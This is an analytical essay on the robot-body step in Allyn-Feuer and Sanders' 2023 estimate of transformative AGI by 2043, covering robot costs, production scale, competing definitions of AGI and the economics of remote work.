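# Robot bodies in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate of transformative AGI by 2043

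## The 2043 estimate and the place of robots in it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI that could do most of the things people do, rather than one kind of task. The term has no settled definition, and a forecast of when AGI will arrive depends heavily on the definition used. In June 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. They used a demanding definition of AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less.

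Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached their estimate by listing ten things that would all have to happen, giving each a probability, and multiplying the probabilities. The fourth is that someone invents capable, cheap robot bodies and factories make them in large numbers. These bodies are machines, humanoid or not, through which an AI can move about and handle objects in places that nobody has prepared for it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave this step a 60% chance.

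Neither author trained as a roboticist. Allyn-Feuer has a doctorate in bioinformatics and in 2023 was director of AI product at the drug company GSK. Sanders has a doctorate in applied physics, had advised chip companies, and in 2023 was a research engineer at OpenAI, though the paper carried a disclaimer that nothing in it reflected OpenAI's beliefs. Both offered their forecasting records as a reason to take their estimate seriously. Sanders had won a top prize in SciCast, a technology forecasting tournament with about 10,000 entrants. In 2016 Allyn-Feuer had predicted, contrary to several car makers' announcements, that cars able to drive themselves without supervision would not be on the market by 2021, because of the many rare situations that arise on the road. Of the predictions they listed, this is the closest to the robot step. However, they chose the list themselves, and Allyn-Feuer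 admitted to other predictions that had turned out less well.

### The contest and its definition

The paper was an entry in the AI Worldviews Contest, an essay competition that Open Philanthropy (2023) set up to find arguments that might change its staff's minds about AI. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funds work on the risks of advanced AI, among other causes. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked entrants two questions. The first was how likely it is that someone develops AGI by January 1, 2043, and the second was how likely an existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI is if AGI arrives by 2070. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered the first question.

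The judges' own probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. The paper's estimate of 0.4% was therefore about 25 times lower than the most sceptical judge's and more than 100 times lower than the least sceptical judge's. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners from 135 submissions, and the paper was not among them. Little can be concluded from this, since Schukraft also wrote that a different panel could reasonably have picked different essays.

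The contest's definition of AGI matters more than its result, because the definition is the only reason the estimate includes a robot step. Open Philanthropy described AGI as AI that one can "quickly and affordably" train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". It said this was "something like" what it meant, called the concept thorny, and added that its real interest was the existential threat from advanced AI. It also welcomed essays on related ideas such as human-level AI.

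Allyn-Feuer and Sanders kept to the main wording and read it strictly. They took "nearly all" tasks to include physical ones, a reading that not everyone accepts. They also required that the systems exist and be in use at scale by 2043. This goes a little beyond the contest's text, which covers what developers could train an AI to do but not how many copies are in use. If a demonstration were enough, a few thousand excellent robots might meet the requirement, but deployment at scale would require a robot industry.

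Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define "roughly human cost" as at most $25 for as much work as one person would do in an hour, or about $50,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours. This limit covers the computation, a share of the cost of training the AI, and a robot body if the job needs one. For physical work, each dollar per hour spent on the body therefore leaves a dollar less for the chips that run it.

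Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would have given a much higher number with a looser definition. Sanders wrote that the odds of AGI by 2043 were "much, much higher" than those of transformative AGI, because he thought the first AGIs would be expensive and better at some tasks than others. Both authors expected AI to change the world a great deal before 2043, which is compatible with their 0.4% estimate.

### Ten probabilities multiplied

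The method rests on conditional probability, the chance of an event given that certain other events have happened. If P(B | A) stands for the chance of B given A, then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

A longer chain works the same way, with each new factor conditional on everything before it:

P(A₁ and A₂ and A₃ …) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × …

Here are the ten steps with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' values. The last two columns, calculated from those values, give the product so far and what the final probability would be if that step alone were certain.

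| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Product so far | Total if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% | 0.67% |
| 2. They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | 1.00% |
| 3. The cost of running an AGI falls below $25 per hour | 16% | 3.84% | 2.50% |
| 4. Makers invent cheap, capable robots and scale them up | 60% | 2.30% | 0.67% |
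| 5. Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.06% | 0.87% |
| 6. Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% | 0.57% |
| 7. Delay caused by AI itself does not | 90% | 0.67% | 0.44% |
| 8. Wars do not | 70% | 0.47% | 0.57% |
| 9. Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% | 0.44% |
| 10. Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% | 0.42% |

The first five steps are technical and industrial, and their probabilities multiply to about 1.1%. The probabilities for the last five multiply to about 38%. Each of these last five is the chance that a disruption does not delay transformative AGI past 2043, assuming it would otherwise have arrived by then. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, for instance, but entered 70% rather than 60% for step 8 because some wars would not cause that much delay.

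The rule above holds for any events, whether or not they are independent, because the conditional probabilities account for the dependence between them. Several early readers mistakenly objected that probabilities can be multiplied only when the events are independent, and that these plainly are not. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they would have given chip production a far lower figure than 46% on its own, but raised it because a world that already had the first four steps would be investing heavily in factories.

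The 60% for robots, step 4, is conditional on the first three steps having already come true, so that there is an AI that can learn nearly any human task, learns faster than people do, and costs less than $25 per hour to run. Read strictly, the estimate assumes that the robot's mind is ready and covers only the body, its price and the number that makers can build. Someone who expects robots to disappoint because software will not control them well enough has a reason to lower step 1 or step 2, but lowering step 4 for the same reason would count that worry twice. The 60% also includes help from AI with the engineering, since Sanders wrote that the conditional forecasts assume AGI, or something close to it, speeds up both progress and investment.

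A better objection is that people are bad at reasoning as if the earlier steps had already happened. Asked about step 5 in a world where steps 1 to 4 have happened, a forecaster tends to picture the present world with a few changes, and so gives too low a probability. Over many steps, these underestimates compound. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of it, admitted that any product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be small, and asked critics to say which values they would change. Raising the probability of each of the five technical steps by one fifth (to 72, 48, 19, 72 and 55%) would multiply the total by about two and a half, to 1%. Reaching the judges' range would take much larger corrections or a different structure for the estimate.

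One reader proposed a different structure that adds events that could put progress toward AGI back on track, such as an international race to build it or an expensive early AGI that is good at science. The original list has five events that could derail progress and none of this kind. The reader gave three such events a 5% chance each, and the total came out at about 14%. Sanders replied that including them was very reasonable and gives much higher numbers. This seems to be the most damaging concession in the exchange, since even very small chances of such events can far outweigh a product of 0.4%.

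Multiplying ten probabilities does not always give a tiny result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' own estimate for 2100 is 41%. They put the chance of cheap, capable robots arriving in quantity at 60% by 2043 and 90% by 2100. Dividing the 41% by the 90% for robots leaves about 46% for the other nine steps together, an average of around 92% each. Their pessimism about 2043 is therefore nearly all about timing. The paper gives no estimate for the years between, but Sanders, guessing "without much thought", suggested 3% for 2053, which is seven times the 2043 estimate.

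### How much the robot step changes the total

According to its heading in the paper, the robot step succeeds if makers scale up robots or if transformative AGI turns out not to need them. The argument for 60% covers only the first possibility, whether the robots will be good, cheap and numerous enough. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give no separate probability that robots won't be needed. Sanders told readers who think robot bodies are unnecessary to drop the step or, equivalently, set it to 100%, and added that the total would still be below 1%.

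It would. With the robot step at 100% the total goes from 0.40% to 0.67%. Most people who doubt that robots are necessary are not certain of it, however, and a choice between 60% and 100% gives them nowhere to stand. The missing half is easy to put back. Let q be the chance that bodies are unnecessary, and keep the authors' 60% for the case where they are necessary. The step then succeeds with probability

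q + (1 − q) × 0.6.

At q = 0.5 this is 0.8, and the total becomes 0.53%. At q = 0.9 it is 0.96, and the total is 0.64%. If the paper's other numbers are kept, the answer to whether AGI needs a body changes the total by at most about a quarter of a percentage point.

The 60% could also be read as covering both halves of the heading. In that case, the chance Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give to the robots themselves must be lower than 60%. If q were 0.2, for example, the robots would have a 50% chance, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Nothing in the paper's argument suggests this reading, and the instruction to enter 100% fits the first one better.

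In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' own estimate, the robot step lowers the total as much as the step on algorithms does, and three other steps lower it more. The cost of running an AGI has the largest effect. If that step were certain, the total would be 2.5%, while making any other single step certain would not raise it above 1%. Disputing the robot step would therefore do little to change their conclusion. In the version with upward pushes, making robots certain adds only about a fifth of a percentage point to the total of 14%, because almost all of that total comes from the pushes.

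The robot step matters more to a reader who rejects most of the other values as too low. Multiplying by 0.6 removes two fifths of whatever the other nine steps leave. For Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, those nine leave 0.67%, so the robot step lowers their estimate by about a quarter of a percentage point. A reader who puts each of the nine at 95% gets a product of 0.95⁹, or 63%, which the robot step lowers to 38%. It takes 25 points off this reader's estimate and is the largest single obstacle on the list, ahead of chips, regulation and war.

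Anyone who accepts the 60% figure for robots can't give transformative AGI by 2043 a chance above 60%, however likely the other steps are. The contest's judges did not publish their reasoning step by step, and they may not have had physical work in mind. If the judge who gave 45% accepted the paper's definition and its figure for robots, that judge would have to give the other nine steps a joint chance of 75%, or about 97% each. On the same assumptions, the judge who gave 10% would have to give them a joint chance of only 17%, or about 82% each. Removing the robot requirement would then raise the first judge's forecast from 45% to 75%, and the second's from 10% to 17%.

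## Why the authors put capable, cheap and numerous robots at 60%

For the robot step to succeed, makers need a body good enough for most physical jobs, a price under the $25 ceiling, and factories that can build tens of millions of robots a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue these points in that order. Three requirements at about 84% each, every one conditional on those before it, would give the 60% they settled on, so they are fairly optimistic about each part.

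### The robots of 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas remarkable, but it had a weak grip and only 28 degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements. A human hand alone has more than 20. Tesla planned 50 for Optimus, the humanoid it was developing.

Degrees of freedom are only a rough guide to what a robot can do. Two robots with 50 each may differ greatly in strength, sense of touch and ability to hold a wet glass. Most physical jobs depend on grasping, holding and using objects, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write little about this beyond their remark on Atlas's grip.

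Robots may also need less advanced hardware than people expect. Benjie Holson, who devised a set of household challenges for robots that included frying an egg, told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots with cameras and simple grippers, some of which had no force sensing, could do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is far more pessimistic. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do people's manual work as well as people do, and for less money, within decades. If he is right, the probability of the robot step should be far below 60%, at least for humanoids. The two opinions are compatible, because a robot that can fry an egg in a test may still be unable to replace a cook.

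Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss walking under the first of their ten steps, on algorithms. Walking matters less to the robot step, which assumes an AI that can learn nearly any human task. It may not need much intelligence anyway. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that the control systems in Boston Dynamics' robots already moved more competently than small animals while using very little computation. Sanders wrote that "we can sleepwalk, but we cannot sleep-reason," and allowed that crude navigation might need much less than a tenth of human intelligence.

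### What a body may cost

The cost of a robot body per hour of work is

hourly cost = price ÷ service life + upkeep,

where service life is the number of hours the body works before its owner must replace it. For a guide to service life, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders looked at trucks, tractors, airliners and computer-controlled milling machines, and arrived at about 20,000 hours. That is ten years on a human schedule of 2,000 hours a year, or a little over two years without a break. They then allotted the body $10 of the $25 an hour, which leaves $15 for the AI. At $10 an hour for 20,000 hours, a body may cost $200,000.

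Some robots were already below that price in 2023. Boston Dynamics sold Spot, a four-legged robot, for $75,000. Tesla had promised Optimus for $20,000 but was not yet selling it. Atlas was a research machine, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had to infer its price. If each lasted 20,000 hours, Spot would cost $3.75 an hour and Optimus $1. The purchase price therefore doesn't look like much of an obstacle. It is harder to know whether a robot at that price could do the work and last 20,000 hours.

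Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' comparison with other machines may overstate how long robots would last. Airliners and tractors last as long as they do because mechanics inspect them and replace worn parts, but the calculation leaves out upkeep. If upkeep costs a tenth of the purchase price each year and the robot works 4,000 hours a year, the highest affordable price falls from $200,000 to about $133,000. Unlike a truck's engine, a robot hand also has many small moving parts that knock against things all day.

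Speed matters too, because the ceiling applies to the work one person does in an hour. A robot that works half as fast as a person needs two hours to do that work, so using a $200,000 body would cost $20 rather than $10.

A robot body can also go out of date before it wears out. If its owner replaces it after five years of 2,000 working hours each, it has worked only 10,000 hours, and the hourly cost doubles. Sanders expected driverless taxis to serve the steady demand through the day, because they would have high fixed costs and low running costs, while human drivers covered the evening peak. Kitchens and shops also have peaks, and a robot bought for the dinner rush will stand idle for much of the day.

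If the body costs $10 an hour, the preceding step (step 3) is also somewhat harder than its wording suggests. An AGI that costs $20 an hour to run would pass step 3, but with the body it would cost $30, which is over the $25 ceiling for physical work. To stay under that ceiling, the AGI would have to cost less than $15 an hour.

### Forty million a year

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate the number of robots from the work to be done. They take the jobs of 500 million people, each working 2,000 hours a year, and treat 80% of those hours as physical:

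500 million × 2,000 × 0.8 = 800 billion hours a year.

Each body can work for 20,000 hours before it wears out, so factories must replace 40 million bodies a year to sustain 800 billion hours of annual work. The replacements cost $8 trillion a year at $200,000 each, or $800 billion at Tesla's promised price of $20,000.

Both the cost and the number depend heavily on service life. This table uses the formulas above and, like the original calculations, leaves out upkeep.

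| Service life (hours) | Highest price at $10 an hour | Hourly cost of a $200,000 body | Hourly cost of a $20,000 body | Bodies needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $50,000 | $40 | $4 | 160 million |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $20 | $2 | 80 million |
| 20,000 | $200,000 | $10 | $1 | 40 million |
| 40,000 | $400,000 | $5 | $0.50 | 20 million |

A short-lived robot can still be affordable if its price is low enough. A $20,000 body would stay within $10 an hour even if it lasted only 2,000 hours, or one human working year. But a low price doesn't reduce the number of robots that factories must build, and at that lifespan the world would need 400 million a year.

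Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that Tesla took 13 years to reach a million cars a year. Making 40 million robots a year would take 40 companies of that size. If all 40 had started in 2023 and grown as Tesla did, they would have reached that output in 2036.

That would be just in time. Making 40 million robots a year would replace those that wear out once the whole fleet is at work, but the fleet has to be built first. If each robot works 4,000 hours a year, 800 billion hours of work a year require 200 million robots. Factories making 40 million a year would need five years to build that many, so they would have to reach full output by the start of 2038. Output could still be growing after that date, but it would then have to pass 40 million a year before the deadline to make up for the slower start. If robots worked only 2,000 hours a year, the fleet would have to be 400 million and full output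 would have to begin by 2033.

Sanders made a prediction on another forum that seems hard to reconcile with a 60% estimate on this timetable. He listed things that would not exist by 2030, including AI that cleans his home, AI retail workers, and an AI that can get into a 2017 Toyota Prius and drive it. If he is right, the robot industry will have at most eight years to go from having no machine that can do the laundry to making 40 million capable robots a year. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks warns that people often confuse the time needed for research with the time needed to put its results to use. He estimates that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid demonstration in the laboratory. If robot hands still needed such an idea in 2023, little or no time would be left to build factories.

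The target of 500 million jobs is lenient in that it covers only about 10% of the world's jobs, while the definition of transformative AGI covers nearly all valuable tasks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can fairly answer that the definition is about which tasks AI can do, and that a tenth of the world's jobs is already a large deployment. A target of robots doing nearly all physical work by 2043 would require about ten times as many robots, or 400 million a year, and a reader who prefers that target should give the step much less than 60%.

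### How good a body a good AI needs

Christiano doubted that the robot step was defined clearly enough to be given a probability. He wrote that the body an AI needs depends completely on how good the AI is. A powerful AI could use the bodies that already existed, while a weak one would need bodies far better than a human's. For an AI in between, humanoids costing millions of dollars each would be enough.

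Sanders replied that existing robot bodies were not good enough for most human jobs, even if a human-level AGI controlled them. Human bodies repair themselves, last for decades, use little energy and have excellent senses. As evidence, he pointed to teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. He wrote that many people around the world would be glad to operate robots for $1 an hour, yet nobody was hiring them.

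This is a good argument because it tests the body separately from the mind. A remote operator already has general intelligence, so if the robot still can't do the job, the cause is mostly something other than a lack of intelligence. By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' figures, a $200,000 robot with a $1-an-hour operator would cost $11 an hour, which is less than many employers in rich countries pay. This was not a large business in 2023, which suggests that the bodies were inadequate, too expensive or too quick to break.

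But a human operator has handicaps that an AI would not. Signals take time to travel, the operator feels little or nothing of what the robot touches, and moving a machine's fingers through a headset or a joystick is clumsy. An AI that runs on the robot and has practised with that body for thousands of hours could probably do more with it. Teleoperation therefore gives a lower limit on what a body can do, and that limit applies to the bodies of 2023 rather than those of 2043.

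Christiano then explained that Sanders had misread him, and that he had used "powerful" AI to mean something more competent than a human. He agreed that a human-level AGI would need cheap, human-like bodies. This seems inconsistent with his earlier remark about humanoids that cost millions of dollars. Only the later position fits the cost ceiling, because a $2 million body would have to work for 200,000 hours, or nearly 23 years without stopping, to cost $10 an hour.

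The two men therefore disagree less about robots than their first exchange suggests. Both expect that an AI about as good as a person would need better or cheaper bodies. Christiano thinks a much better AI could use existing bodies, and teleoperation by humans can't settle whether he is right. He also called the whole matter a digression. He thinks AI that automates research and development would bring AGI much sooner, and that this matters far more than the state of robots in 2023.

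### Whether the 60% assumes that cheap AGI already exists

The 60% assumes that AGI is already available for less than $25 an hour. Yet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue for it mainly from the robots of 2023, the service lives of ordinary machines and the growth of a car company, none of which depends on AGI. They do expect AGI to speed up work on robots, but they don't include robots when they summarize where the condition changed their thinking. They list chip factories, power plants, the efficiency of chips, and the risks of regulation, war and pandemics.

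The reader who proposed adding events that could put progress back on track also thought that better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper AGI and better robotic control were all part of a single trend, and that this trend and the supply of chips would increase each other. If the first three steps had a joint chance of 60% and every other value stayed the same, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 6%. Including robots in that 60% would raise the total to 10%, and including chips and power as well would raise it to 23%.

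Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can answer, as they did about chips, that their conditional probabilities already allow for such connections. But the objection still holds if success in the first three steps makes the robot step more likely than 60%.

For robots, the objection is partly right. Control is software, so it should improve along with the rest of AI. Better software can't strengthen a gearbox that wears out after 3,000 hours, but it can handle the machine more gently and compensate for an imprecise hand. Developing that software may also require robots. Sanders argued that AI would have to learn many physical tasks from real-world experience, because simulations are imperfect, and that driverless-car companies had to put whole fleets on the road for this reason. An AI that has already learned nearly every physical task would presumably have needed many robots to do so. So if step 2 has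 succeeded for physical work, decent robots probably already exist, and the remaining work is mostly making them cheaper and building more.

Sanders did not think that early AGI would remove physical limits. He wrote that even with a superhuman AGI, he did not expect a move away from semiconductor transistors in less than 15 years. He argued that if labour became free, capital would be the constraint, and that companies could already hire millions of clever people for AI research but choose not to. When a reader suggested that an AGI working day and night might be three or four times as productive as a person, he answered that even a fourfold gain might not change much if research depends equally on labour and capital. On the simplest economic formula for that case, output grows with the square root of labour, so four times the labour gives twice the output. According to *Explosive Growth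 Bet*, he also bet Matthew Barnett, who expects much more from AI, that neither the world's output nor its energy use would rise more than 30% above its previous peak in any single year before 2043.

These arguments work better for chip factories and power plants than for robots. Doubling output would still matter a great deal to robot design, since if AGI arrived in 2033, the ten remaining years would produce something like twenty years of design work. Capital would also be easier to raise, because an AGI that can do nearly any job but has no body gives investors a strong reason to pay for bodies. The lack of such an AI is one reason few people wanted to buy humanoids in 2023.

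How much AGI could help with robots depends on when it arrives. Sanders thought that transformative AGI, if it came by 2043, would probably come near the end of the period. Cheap AGI that arrived in 2041 would be too late to help much with robots, because the factories would have had to reach full output by 2038. But Sanders also expected AGI to exist for quite some time before transformative AGI, and even expensive AGI could be well worth its price for designing robots. At $1,000 an hour, it would be too expensive for stacking shelves, but a company would gladly pay that rate to design a better hand for millions of robots.

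The 60% estimate combines these cases. Suppose there is a 25% chance that some kind of AGI arrives early enough to help with both design and factories, and that robots then have a 90% chance, the figure Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give for 2100. Robots would need a 50% chance in the other cases for the overall figure to be 60%. On these assumptions, a reader who is confident that AGI will arrive by the early 2030s would use something close to 90%, and one who expects it around 2040 would use about 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not divide their estimate this way, but their 60% is easier to defend as an average over arrival dates than as the chance in a world that has had cheap AGI for years.

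## Whether transformative AGI needs robot bodies

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defend the need for robots by imagining an AGI that is as capable as a person, costs $25 an hour and exists only in data centres. They think it could take over some driving of heavy machinery, but would otherwise compete only for jobs that people do entirely on computers and that pay more than $25 an hour. About 90% of the world's workers earn less than that, so few jobs would be at risk. They also don't expect many new uses, because personal assistants, including ones who run errands, are already available for $25 an hour or less, and most people can't afford one or don't hire one.

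Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that an AGI without a body would change little. They also make a simpler argument about wording, that "nearly all" valuable tasks must include physical ones. The argument about wording is sound, because physical jobs pay about half of all wages even in the United States, and the other half is not "nearly all". The first argument is much weaker.

### An AGI without a body

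The 90% figure is a share of workers, but the effect on the economy depends on what they earn. If the best-paid tenth earned $40 an hour on average and everyone else earned $5, the best-paid tenth would receive 47% of all wages. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the world's workforce at 5 billion, so a tenth of it is 500 million people. They also use 500 million jobs as an example of a deployment large enough to matter globally. If half of the best-paid tenth worked entirely on computers, the AGI could compete for 250 million jobs paying at least $12.5 trillion a year. That is about 6% of the $200 trillion they expect the world economy to produce in 2042.

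The AGI could also cost much less than $25 an hour, which is only a ceiling. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' 80% range for the computation AGI would need ran from a ten-thousandth of the human brain's to ten thousand times as much. With a range that wide, a cost just under the ceiling would be a coincidence. At $2 an hour, the AGI would also undercut office workers in many poorer countries, and people who could never pay for a human assistant could afford to use it.

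Their requirement that AGI be in use at scale also makes the robot step harder. Without that requirement, the step would still need a robot that can do physical work for no more than a human worker costs, but not the factories to build 40 million robots a year. If the requirements for bodies, prices and factories each have about an 84% chance of being met, removing the factory requirement raises the probability of the robot step from 60% to about 71%.

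Allyn-Feuer and Sanders support that requirement with an argument about existential risk. They divide possible catastrophes into two kinds. In the first, a superintelligent AI does something exceptional once, such as designing a virus that kills everyone, so its cost per hour and its ability to do other jobs hardly matter. In the second, AIs do so much ordinary work that they displace people. Because the contest's definition mentions both cost and a wide range of tasks, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders infer that Open Philanthropy was worried about the second kind.

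This inference is reasonable from the definition alone, but the second contest question concerned losing control of an AGI, which could happen in either way. Ordinary work in bulk also need not be physical. AIs could write the world's software, manage its investments and run its companies while people still did the physical work.

One reader argued that even an expensive superhuman AGI would threaten a catastrophe and should therefore count. He removed the steps on cost and robots, which raised the overall probability from 0.4% to about 4%, and then the step on chips and power, which raised it to 9%. Another reader, Zach Stein-Perlman, called the contest's definition "a much higher bar than the-thing-we-should-be-paying-attention-to", which he thought was closer to the ability to take over. Sanders kept to the contest's main definition, but agreed that a looser one, such as AI that more than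 doubles the world's output, would deserve a higher probability.

### Automating research before physical work

Christiano prefers to forecast AI's economic impact. He thinks it matters little that AI will be unable to do some tasks, because people are also unable to do some tasks and still have a large economic impact. He partly blamed Open Philanthropy's question, and wrote that he would make much the same arguments if it had asked when electricity production would grow 100,000-fold.

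He also thinks that the harder physical tasks are to automate, the more likely AI is to automate research first. He expects an "explosion of automated R&D which drives automation of physical labor". On this view, robots result from the transformation, so they shouldn't be listed as a precondition for it. But if AI automated research in 2040 and the factories took five years to build, the robots could still arrive too late to meet the contest's definition by 2043.

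Open Philanthropy had allowed for this view. In its footnote defining AGI, it also welcomed essays on transformative AI and on PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation, had introduced the term PASTA in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) for AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He calls AI transformative if it leads to a "qualitatively different future", as the Industrial Revolution did, and he thinks something narrower than AGI could do this.

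It is less clear whether PASTA itself needs a body. Karnofsky imagines that developers might train it to download papers, take notes, and design experiments and manufacturing processes. It can do all of this through a computer, but somebody has to run the experiments. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he says the weakest point in his case is that AI might automate 99% of research and still be held up by the last 1%.

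If a share p of the time that research takes stays at human speed and everything else becomes instantaneous, research can become at most 1/p times as fast. The limit is 100 times if p is 1%, but only four times if p is 25%. Laboratories could raise the limit by hiring more technicians or choosing experiments better, though cell cultures would still take as long to grow. Karnofsky accepts that progress could be explosive only if people kept no more than a small set of tasks.

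He also points out that the automation need not cover the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop better computers, solar panels, space probes, and robots for mining and manufacturing. His scenario therefore also includes robots, but their work is easier than in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate, because a company can design a mine or factory around its machines in a way it can't with a stranger's kitchen.

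### What other definitions require

Several definitions of AGI are at least as strict about physical work as the contest's. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Taken literally, this is stricter than the contest's definition. Karnofsky suspects that some of the researchers had a weaker AI in mind when they answered, which would make their dates too early for the literal wording. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on general AI that includes a test in which a robot must assemble a model car.

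Other definitions of AGI do not require a body. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, a scale that ranks general systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarizes it, a "competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues hold that physical abilities make a system more general but are not required for generality.

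*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) criticizes that choice as unexplained, since physical tasks seem no harder to specify than mental ones, and argues that ranking the mental above the physical is a value judgement. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) explain a similar choice. They leave out motor skills and touch because they aim to test the mind, and those abilities depend on the quality of a machine's parts. They define AGI as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and test it in ten areas such as reasoning, memory and vision, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. An AI could score 100% without being able to do physical tasks such as making a bed, and Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

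Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this seems to leave out physical tasks such as locomotion and so isn't truly general. A forecast of AGI in Hassabis's sense is not about robots, so it can't be compared with the 0.4% as if both described the same event. A cognitive definition can still be very demanding. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one that requires AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, which is far beyond the contest's standard for mental work, but requires no physical work.

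OpenAI's charter is harder to classify because it describes AGI as outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work" without mentioning bodies. If "most" means more than half of all work, an AGI would need to do at least some physical work, since remote jobs make up slightly less than half of the total in the United States. It would not need to do any physical work if OpenAI meant only work at a computer.

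Some roboticists have a separate name for the physical goal. *Physical AI* (2026) uses "Physical AGI" for a system that can act in many environments and bodies and learn what it lacks without a redesign for each task. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) sets out five levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars. The highest is an all-purpose robot that can meet a wide range of people's daily needs. The extra adjective would be unnecessary if everyone took AGI to include physical work. So Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right about the contest's wording, but their reading is not the usual meaning of AGI.

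A much older idea is that intelligence itself depends on having a body. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) calls embodiment the foundation of general intelligence, on the grounds that acting in the world gives a system goals, accurate perception and the ability to adapt. If that is right, even an AGI that will only do office work needs a robot body. But the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues count against a strong version of the idea, since GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing without a body. It got no marks for storing long-term memories, but nothing suggests that it failed because it lacked a body. In the 2043 estimate, the idea would be a reason to lower the probabilities of the steps on algorithms and learning.

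### How much work people can do remotely

The effect of an AGI without a body depends on how much of the economy's work it can do remotely. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman sorted nearly 1,000 American occupations using survey answers about working conditions. For example, they classed an occupation as impossible to do from home if most of its workers said they were outdoors every day. They found that 37% of jobs could be done entirely from home and that these paid 46% of all wages. By those figures, the average job that can be done from home pays about 45% more than the average job that can't.

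In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Barnett looked at tasks instead of whole jobs. He had the language model GPT-4o label every task in the same database as remote or not, and checked a small sample by hand. It labelled 34% of tasks as remote. But the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three in only 18%. Barnett suggests that the difference from Dingel and Neiman's 37% arises because the pandemic lowered people's standards for what counts as doing a job from home. For example, a doctor can see patients by video but can't examine them properly.

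The 13% gives Allyn-Feuer and Sanders some support, because an AGI without a body could seldom replace a worker unless the job changed. But employers can reorganize work. A firm with ten surveyors who each spend half the week writing reports could have five of them do all the fieldwork and the AI write the reports.

All these figures are for the United States, and the share is probably lower in poorer countries, where more people farm, build and sell in person. In their example of 500 million jobs, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that 80% of the work would need robots, which leaves 20% for an AGI without a body.

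### If only remote work becomes unlimited

Whether such an AGI would transform the economy depends on how well remote work can replace physical work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If remote work becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work, employers raise the ratio of remote to physical work by σ%. When σ is below 1, employers mostly need both kinds of work together, and the kind that gets cheaper loses share of total spending. Barnett gives the example of farming, which once made up most of the economy in many countries but, after mechanization, accounts for only 1 or 2% of American output. When σ is above 1, the kind that gets cheaper gains share, as textiles did in Britain during the Industrial Revolution.

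The usual formula is the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, production function. If R is the amount of remote work, N the amount of physical work and Y total output, then

Y = [α × R^ρ + (1 − α) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Suppose R, N and Y all start at 1, and α, the share of output that comes from remote work, is 0.4. R then grows without limit while N stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the term with R shrinks towards zero, so Y approaches 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If σ is 0.8, then ρ is −0.25 and Y approaches 1/0.6⁴, or about 7.7. If σ is 1 or more, Y grows without limit.

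| Elasticity σ | Output with 100 times the remote work | With 1,000 times | With unlimited remote work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 16 | no ceiling |
| 4 | 31 | 298 | no ceiling |

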